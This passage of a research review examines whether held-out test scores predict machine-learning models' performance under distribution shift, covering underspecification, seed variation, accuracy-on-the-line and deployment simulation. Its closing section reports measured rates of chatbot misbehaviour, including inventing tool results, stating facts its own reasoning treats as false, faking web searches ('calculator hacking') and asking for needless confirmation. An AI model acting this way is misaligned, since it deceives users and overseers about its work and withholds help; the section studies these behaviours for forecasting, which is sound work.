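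"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports the results of training the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most heavily pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The paper also tests a larger network, pretrained on 300 million pictures and then fine-tuned 30 times. This network was far more accurate on corrupted pictures, but its standard deviation was still 1.9 points on those with heavily altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on clean ones.

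The copies differed less on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5 points. For the larger network, copies with better ordinary scores also tended to do better on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47).

The problem also appeared in medical models, in a setting closer to actual use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The researchers compared two of the copies closely and found that their stated probabilities of disease were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. The standard test could not have shown a hospital with the new type of camera which copy to install.

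For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on the held-out set again stayed within one point, while accuracy on HANS varied widely. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07. Across twelve stress tests, the correlations with the MNLI score ran from −0.07 to 0.43. They were highest for sentences with spelling mistakes, so the held-out score gave some information about performance under that shift.

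In another test, the models had to decide whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to a person named by profession, and the sentence always contained enough information to tell. All 100 copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test, but the correlation between a copy's preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Copies with nearly the same accuracy therefore differed in how strongly they followed gender stereotypes. Those from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another.

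These correlations come from copies of one design, which have nearly equal held-out scores. Models of different designs and sizes have a much wider range of held-out scores, and the next section examines whether those scores predict performance under shift.

### Splitting the data by structure

The stress tests above required new examples. Researchers can also create a shift within an existing dataset if they split it by structure instead of using the usual random split. They keep a whole class of examples, such as the longest sentences, out of training and test the model on that class.

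An early example for neural networks is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. It is a small artificial language of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Networks that did almost perfectly on a random split failed on most commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) compared several splits of SPIDER, a set of questions that models must translate into database queries. T5, a text model from 2019, translated 78.6% of test questions correctly when the split was random, 60.1% when the test required forms of query absent from training, and 50.0% when it consisted of the longest questions. Part of that last drop may not come from the shift, since long questions are probably harder even for a model trained on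 them. Testing the model trained on the random split on long questions alone would separate the two causes.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, designed an experiment that better isolates the cause of failure. They trained small language models from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some roads blocked. In pretraining, the models saw random walks over every map, including the test maps, so they could learn which points were neighbours. In fine-tuning, they saw shortest routes on a single map of 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, a model had to write the compass directions of a shortest route without intermediate reasoning.

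The researchers then tested two kinds of input that the fine-tuning data lacked. On new maps, with routes no longer than those in training, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On routes longer than any in training, the success rate fell to 77% for 21 to 30 steps and 53% for 31 to 40 steps. A held-out test drawn from the fine-tuning distribution would have contained neither kind of input, so it could not have shown which would cause more failures.

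The decline occurred mainly because the models could not reliably continue the procedure for long enough, though long routes also offer more opportunities for error. Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, each short enough to resemble the training routes. For the 31-to-40-step routes, the models solved both halves separately in about 80% of cases. In those cases, they produced a correct full route only 59% of the time.

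More training on the same data did not fix this. Reinforcement learning never did better than the best supervised model, and choosing the shortest of ten attempts raised success but did not stop the decline. Adding a few longer routes helped much more. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and 80-step routes made the results worse. A held-out sample of 10,000 routes from the data that included the 32- and 34-step routes would contain about a hundred of them. The examples that largely fixed the failure would therefore also have revealed it in testing, if someone had sorted the results by length.

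Models sometimes do well on splits by structure. *CC-Mediation* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to judge when a mediator should step into a dispute between people from different cultures. Two larger models scored 98.1% on the ordinary split, and between 95.2% and 97.9% when the researchers removed either the five most common scenario texts or every scenario about tolerance of neighbours from the training data. The smallest model got worse under every shift. But all the scenarios came from one source, so the withheld ones may still have resembled the rest in ways the split did not control for.

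### Do learners' biases answer the argument?

The success on new maps supports the main reply to the disagreement bound, which is that the argument proves too much. The bound applies to any two functions, so it allows for a classifier that recognises cats in every photograph except those taken on a Tuesday, though no ordinary training procedure is likely to produce one. It also allows for a model that scores perfectly on its own map and fails on every other map, yet Tong and colleagues' models transferred well. Every learning procedure is more likely to produce some rules than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency that researchers call its inductive bias. According to this reply, inductive biases rule out most of the conceivable alternatives, and what a held-out test cannot exclude rarely matters in practice.

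The experiment with 100 BERTs supports part of this reply. All the copies had the same design, pretraining and data, and their shared biases restricted what they learned. Nearly all of them were right when word overlap pointed to the correct answer, and none scored above 4% on passives where it pointed to the wrong one. But the shared bias favoured the wrong rule on passives, and it allowed accuracies from 0% to 66% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. The alternatives that survive training may be few compared with all conceivable functions and still differ greatly on Q.

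McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to the model being a "low-bias learner". They think training could settle on many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that small accidents decided which one each copy reached. They suggest either building stronger biases into the models or training them on a wider range of sentence structures.

The reply also changes what would count as evidence of success on Q. If a model copes with new inputs because its training procedure favours the right kind of rule, a developer needs evidence that the procedure favours such a rule, and a high score on P is not enough. Results from many earlier models under similar shifts might be enough, which is why correlations across models matter to this dispute.

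### Seed-to-seed variation in newer and larger models

BERT is small and old by current standards. A larger model pretrained on far more text might learn the same rule in every run. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives this some support, though most of it also comes from small models.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was largely stable from seed to seed. Only two runs stood out, and both had suffered visible disturbances during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The tests were ordinary benchmarks, which BERT's copies had also passed with nearly equal scores, so the stability on them does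 not rule out a spread like the one on HANS.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for such a spread directly. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their seeds. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

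On held-out questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on mixed questions, but most models scored near the top of the held-out scale whether they generalised or not. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, was no better guide. The tenth of the models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 that reached 30% on mixed questions.

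In a further experiment, Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. They trained two weak models to reproduce the internal activity of a strong one on ordinary pretraining text, and kept this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the weak models to imitate the strong model's outputs instead, agreement on the most likely next piece of text rose from 81% to about 84%, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed at around 7%. Closer agreement on P therefore did not improve performance on Q, as the disagreement bound allows. Copying internal activity also helped Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters on questions that require two steps of reasoning.

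For some skills, the random seed determines whether a model succeeds almost completely or fails. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group when tested on longer numbers than they had seen. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), earlier work found the same pattern on many language tasks, with success becoming more likely as models grow. Larger models may therefore vary less across seeds on any given task, but they could still split on harder tasks, as small models do on easier ones.

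Experiments with models of a billion parameters or more have mostly repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests in every case it tested. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), the variance across five runs of preference training was at least 27 times as high for Mistral-7B as for LLaMA-2-7B on every measure. The researchers chose a setting where small changes had unusually large effects, so the figure is not typical, but it shows that two models of the same size can differ greatly in stability.

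The largest model in these studies has 27 billion parameters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training the model to answer in a certain style also increased a measure of stereotyped answers. The increase appeared with all three seeds but ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. A single run would have shown the direction of the side effect but given a poor estimate of its size.

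HANS can no longer settle the matter for the newest models, because it has been public since 2019 and they may have been trained on its sentences. A new test would also need many separately pretrained copies of the model. Van der Wal and colleagues list several sets of repeated pretraining runs, but the set with the largest models has only ten runs, at seven billion parameters each, and its developers have not released the intermediate versions they analysed. An older result suggests that shared words still influenced models after BERT. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, picked irrelevant statements 35.5% of the time when they shared words with the question, compared with 21.1% otherwise.

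## The view that held-out scores predict performance under shift

Developers usually choose among models that differ far more than the 100 copies of BERT did, and whose held-out scores may be 20 or 30 points apart. Several research groups have found that, over a range that wide, accuracy on P closely predicts accuracy on Q, even when the shift lowers every model's score. If this were true in general, most of the failures that the disagreement bound allows would be rare in practice.

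### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps ImageNet's creators had used to build its validation set. They took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

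Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. The most accurate network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, however. The top network came third on the new test, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If almost a decade of tuning models against the old test had led to adaptive overfitting, the newest models would probably have improved on the old pictures but hardly at all on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

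They supported this with two more versions of the test, drawn from the same pool of photographs. For each picture, they knew the share of workers who had agreed that it showed its assigned category. That share averaged 73% in the main version, where accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in a version with an average of 85%, and rose by 2.1 points in one with 93%. The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, so the 14-point difference came from a detail of how they chose the pictures. In each version, the old scores still predicted the new ones linearly.

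### The probit scale

Percentages are an awkward scale for such lines because a rise from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half the errors. Researchers therefore often convert accuracies with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% about 2.

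On this scale, a line has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + intercept.

In an invented example, the line relating accuracy on P to accuracy under shift has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6 on the probit scale. A model with 90% accuracy on P has a probit value of 1.28. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.68, which converts to about 75% accuracy under the shift.

| Accuracy on P | Probit value | After subtracting 0.6 | Accuracy on Q | Loss in points |
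|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.60 | 27% | 23 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.68 | 75% | 15 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 85% | 10 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.73 | 96% | 3 |

The loss in points shrinks as models improve, although the shift is the same for all of them. ImageNetV2 fits this pattern fairly well. The most accurate network lost 10.7 points and AlexNet lost 12.5, but on the probit scale they lost 0.36 and 0.31 respectively.

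Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Every picture has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Every classifier has a skill s, and it gets a picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). That is the probability that s − τ plus a standard normal random number is above zero. Averaged over the pictures, the sum has mean s − μ and variance σ² + 1, so

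accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore linear in skill on both tests, so the probit on Q is a linear function of the probit on P. The slope is √(σ_P² + 1) / √(σ_Q² + 1), and the intercept is (μ_P − μ_Q) / √(σ_Q² + 1). A slope of 1 means difficulty varies equally on P and Q, and a negative intercept means Q is harder on average.

They offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. It depends on the strong assumption that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. If one classifier relies on shape and another on background, a fish on a kitchen table may be easy for the first and hard for the second, in which case the picture has no single level of difficulty.

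### Thousands of models on one line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and scored each on held-out data and on shifted data. For each shift they calculated R², the share of the variation in shifted scores explained by a linear fit on the probit scale.

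| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten categories | A reconstruction of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
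| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

In the experiments, changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of data from the training distribution changed its scores on the held-out and shifted tests but kept them on the same line. A network trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 was much less accurate on both tests, but its two scores were related in the same way as those of the best networks.

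Miller and colleagues also proved that a line must appear in a simplified case. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds of points in a space of many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds' centres in a random direction and also changes the clouds' width and the distance between them. In such a space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the random movement hardly affects a linear classifier's output. The changes in width and distance multiply every classifier's probit value by the same factor. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers.

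### Effective robustness

If better held-out accuracy already brings better accuracy on Q, researchers who want to know whether a training method adds robustness have to subtract that effect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, do this with a measure called effective robustness. They fit a line to ordinary models, using a scale much like the probit, and write β(a) for the accuracy on Q that the line gives a model with accuracy a on P. The effective robustness of a model f is then

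ρ(f) = accuracy of f on Q − β(accuracy of f on P).

On the invented line, β(90%) is about 75% and β(95%) is about 85%. A model that scores 90% on P and 80% on Q therefore has an effective robustness of +5 points. A second model that scores 95% on P and 82% on Q has an effective robustness of −3 points, although it makes fewer errors on Q. A developer who only wants accuracy on Q should choose the second model, but a researcher looking for ways to reduce the shift's effect on accuracy should study how the first was trained.

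Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which came from attempts to improve robustness. On unaltered pictures from other sources, most of these attempts gave no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts. The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and their advantage was small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories scored 2.1 points above the prediction, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google, scored 0.23 points below it.

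Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues tested whether networks kept the right answer across neighbouring frames of a video. Networks trained to withstand tiny changes to pictures, chosen to cause errors, were 6.7 points above the line on average, but they scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than comparable networks without this training. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the line predicted a very low score.

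### What a developer needs in order to use the line

A held-out score does not reveal the intercept. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6, a model that scores 90% on P is predicted to score 75% on Q. With an intercept of −1.2, the prediction is 53%. To find out which line applies, researchers must already have scored other models on labelled data from Q. Two models are enough to draw a line, but it takes many more to show that models in general lie close to it.

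A developer who has those labelled examples can test the new model on them directly. The line is more useful when the examples belong to someone else, when testing is expensive, or when the developer has not built the model yet. It can also help the developer choose between models, because the one with the better held-out score should also do better on Q, unless the two scores are nearly equal.

The line cannot reveal a shift that nobody has thought of. In the customer-message example, a developer could have predicted the new classifier's accuracy on telephone transcripts if earlier classifiers had been scored on them. If no one had expected telephone messages, no one would have collected those scores, and there would have been no line. Even a correct prediction of 75% accuracy would not show which quarter of the inputs the classifier will get wrong.

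Miller and colleagues suggest a partial solution to this. Lines often appear for families of similar shifts, so a developer who has seen one for some shifts can reasonably expect one for related shifts. That supports choosing the model with the best held-out score, but the developer still doesn't know the new line's intercept. Unlabelled data may provide some of the missing information, since *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line.

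### Where the relation is weak

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals. A model must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model type's scores over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

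Even a simple corruption can weaken the relation. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. Their theory suggests that the noise harms some classifiers more than others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so pictures vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The noise was equally strong in all directions, so it swamped those in which pictures vary little, and classifiers that relied on those directions lost more accuracy. To test this, they generated noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures, and R² rose to 0.93.

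The relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift can also be nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures were close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among the more accurate models. A line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger models' scores on ImageNet-A.

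Models pretrained on other data may also follow a different line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual CIFAR-10 line, but networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning were on a different line and lost less accuracy under the shift. For the wildlife photographs, even fine-tuned networks had a separate line. A developer therefore has to know which earlier models are comparable with the new one.

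### Where the relation is reversed

The held-out score is only a poor guide in these exceptions, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that a higher score can also go with worse performance under shift. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained thousands of last layers with a method that pushes them to use different features, which produced a wider range. Across this range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

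Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical stripe of models with almost equal held-out scores and very different scores at the new hospital, much like the BERT copies on HANS. Many studies also keep only the version of each model with the best held-out score. This discards any version with lower held-out accuracy but better results elsewhere, so these studies cannot find a trade-off even if one exists.

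The researchers then tried five more datasets and found inverse relations of varying strength in four, two of which consist of text. In one, a small BERT model sorted abstracts of research papers into 172 subjects and showed a clear trade-off when tested on papers from another period. In the other, the model had to recognise abusive comments, and the trade-off was larger after full fine-tuning than after training only the last layer. For portraits from school yearbooks, the relation was mostly positive, with a slight trade-off among the most accurate models. For hospital records, the held-out score remained a good guide to performance under shift.

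A shortcut alone can make accuracy on Q fall as accuracy on P rises. For example, a classifier might tell land birds from water birds by their shape, which gives the right answer 85% of the time on both P and Q. It might also use the background, which gives the right answer 95% of the time on P but only 50% on Q. If it uses the background for a share w of the pictures, chosen at random, and shape for the rest, its accuracy is 85 + 10w percent on P and 85 − 35w percent on Q. Using the background more often therefore lowers accuracy on Q by 3.5 points for every point it adds on P. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a shortcut feature reduces the error on P and raises it on Q if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough.

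### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied what happens when a model also memorises wrong labels. They trained nearly 400 networks to recognise five kinds of place in satellite pictures. In 90% of the training pictures, particular regions of the world were paired with particular labels, which gave the networks a shortcut. They also added random errors to the training labels, with a probability of 0.5, and tested the networks on pictures from a later period.

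Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate on the later pictures. When the labels were correct, the relation was positive despite the regional shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, when training on the wrong labels stopped before the networks had memorised them all. With wrong labels but no shortcut, there was almost no relation. In this experiment, therefore, the relation was negative only when there was a shortcut and the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

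Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier. The features that determine the answer cannot account for a wrong label, so the classifier must use irrelevant details to fit it. On P, the effects of these details largely cancel out. If a shift moves many of them against the classifier's weights, their combined effect can be large.

Suppose the classifier uses m irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift pushes them against their weights by a weighted average of at least γ, with random variation σ around each feature's average push. If C is the highest score that the classifier gives to any input in the positive class, and C is at most mτγ, the shift reverses its answer on such an input with probability at least

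1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 0.25 and C = 1, this lower bound is 63% for 50 irrelevant features and above 99.9% for 100. The total push grows with the number of features, while C stays the same.

More data can therefore make the problem worse. In a simulation with 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them. Accuracy rose on P and fell on Q. But the simulated shift was unusually adversarial, because the researchers chose its direction after training to oppose the classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues' proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, and this one was not. The shift in the satellite experiment was not designed this way, but the experiment had a very high rate of label errors. Neither experiment shows how often reversals occur in practice.

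Teney and colleagues think the relation between held-out scores and scores under shift depends mostly on the size of the shift. They expect the two scores to rise together under mild shifts, and to be weakly or inversely related under larger ones, as more of the patterns in the training data become misleading. They admit that this ordering is informal, and stress that a developer cannot know in advance where a task falls in it. The developer therefore cannot tell from held-out scores alone whether a model that scores higher will also do better under shift.

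### Lines for language models

Early results for text were encouraging. In 2020, researchers rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and again found that models' old scores linearly predicted their new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the same year that pretrained transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, lost much less accuracy on new kinds of text than older designs did, but that larger transformers were not always more robust.

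Later results were mixed. Teney and colleagues point to a publication in which higher held-out scores went with lower scores under shift on three tests of natural language inference. In the same publication, higher held-out scores went with higher scores under shift on question-answering tests, where the shifts were milder.

The models in these studies classified text or picked out answers. For models that generate text, researchers often compare losses, where lower is better, instead of accuracies. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models on the Pile, a large public text collection. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert between words and numbers, and the researchers varied the amount of text and several training settings. Loss on text from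 the Pile was nearly linearly related to loss on a separate collection of code in many programming languages. Pile loss predicted code loss better than did the property of the models' internal structure that the researchers set out to examine.

This is evidence for the line, but for a fairly mild shift. The Pile already includes a good deal of code, so P and Q probably overlapped substantially. The models also shared a design and a data source, and they differed enough in quality to make a trend easy to see. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Python programs, loss before fine-tuning no longer strongly predicted loss afterwards. Loss is also averaged over all the text, so it can hide differences on a particular task, as it did among Yang and Park's models.

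### One model on eight inference tests

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether success under one shift helps predict success under another. The researchers used two families of openly available language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. They left out sentence pairs labelled "neutral", so each remaining pair had two possible labels and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

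The table shows average accuracy over three runs for four of the seven models, each fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples. The researchers used the version of each model with the best SNLI score.

| Test | Contents | OPT 2.7B | OPT 30B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (held-out) | Sentences based on picture captions | 94.2% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten kinds of speech and writing | 78.6% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
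| SciTail | School science questions | 74.1% | 76.8% | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 66.4% | 70.7% | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs built to expose word-overlap and similar shortcuts | 51.4% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool models | 50.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 50.4% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Near-identical sentences with rearranged words | 50.6% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

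OPT 30B scored 96.1% on held-out data, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. OLMo2 7B scored more than five points lower on held-out data but 15 points higher on PAWS. On science questions, however, the smallest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model by 13 points.

The published averages for all seven models show how much the predictive value of the held-out score depends on the shift. The rank correlation between accuracy on SNLI and accuracy on MNLI is 0.93, so a developer could have used either to predict how the models would rank on the other. The correlation is 0.29 for HANS and −0.11 for PAWS. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between MNLI and PAWS is large.

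Larger and better-trained models tend to do well on many tests at once, which can make two tests look more closely related than they are. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through fine-tuning and removed the part of each score that the held-out score could predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. At many points t during fine-tuning, record the held-out score and the score on each other test d.
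2. For each test, fit a smooth curve f_d that predicts its score from the held-out score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual, e_d(t) = score on d at t − f_d(held-out score at t).
4. For each pair of tests, calculate the correlation between their residuals, called a partial correlation.

Suppose that, at one point in training, the curves predict 70% on SciTail and 60% on HANS, and the model scores 74% and 57%, so the residuals are +4 and −3. If the two residuals usually have the same sign, the partial correlation is positive, and when the model does better than predicted on one test, it tends to do better than predicted on the other. A residual resembles effective robustness, except that its baseline comes from different stages of one model's training rather than from a collection of models.

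The partial correlations followed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and they were not clearly different after fine-tuning on MNLI. Using straight lines instead of smooth curves made little difference.

These results do not refute the linear trend across models, since a partial correlation within one model's training is a different measure. Some of the irregularity may also be noise, because there were only three runs per setting and the OPT models' scores on the other tests fluctuated during fine-tuning. All the tests concern one task, and the researchers could not establish whether the models had seen any of them in pretraining. Larger fine-tuning sets might give steadier results.

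The accuracy figures are the more serious warning against relying on a single out-of-distribution test. A team that fine-tuned on SNLI would have found OPT 30B slightly better than OLMo2 32B if its only out-of-distribution test was MNLI, but 20 points worse if that test was PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several tests, and each of their models did poorly on at least one. But even seven tests cover only the shifts their designers chose, and a developer still needs some reason to think that one of the tests resembles the inputs the model will receive.

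## The view that the test should be drawn from real use

The third view is that a developer who wants to know the error rate on Q should draw the test from Q instead of P. The confidence interval of an ordinary held-out test then applies to Q. The developer doesn't have to guess which shortcuts the model has learned or find the intercept of a line. In the customer-message example, a few hundred labelled messages from after the telephone line opened would have revealed the higher error rate.

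However, a model has no real use to sample before its release, and real conversations do not come with right answers. Developers can partly solve the first problem by sampling people's conversations with the current model, which probably resemble those they will have with its successor. They can partly solve the second by having another language model grade the replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

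Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample:** Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate:** The new model, X, writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
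3. **Audit:** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast:** Developers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check:** After release, the same grader scores real conversations with X.

Deployment simulation has model X continue conversations that began with model Y. It uses the share of X's replies flagged for some behaviour, r(X → Y), to estimate the share flagged in X's real use, r(X). The opening of a conversation may contain several of Y's replies, and the user never answers X. Letting the conversation run for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

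OpenAI already had a test made of real conversations, Challenging Prompts, but it had chosen those conversations because earlier models misbehaved in them, so failure rates on the test do not directly give the rate in ordinary use. Selection can also change what a test measures. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited published benchmarks for their coverage of eight aspects of interaction with users. They found that Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, covered four at least partly, while Arena-Hard, which consists of prompts filtered from the same site, covered one.

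Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 did the grading. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

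### How good the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
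| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast was for tool results, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Its worst was for calculator hacking, a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled and was 21 times higher than the forecast.

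The correlation between forecast and actual rates over 60 pairs of category and model was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

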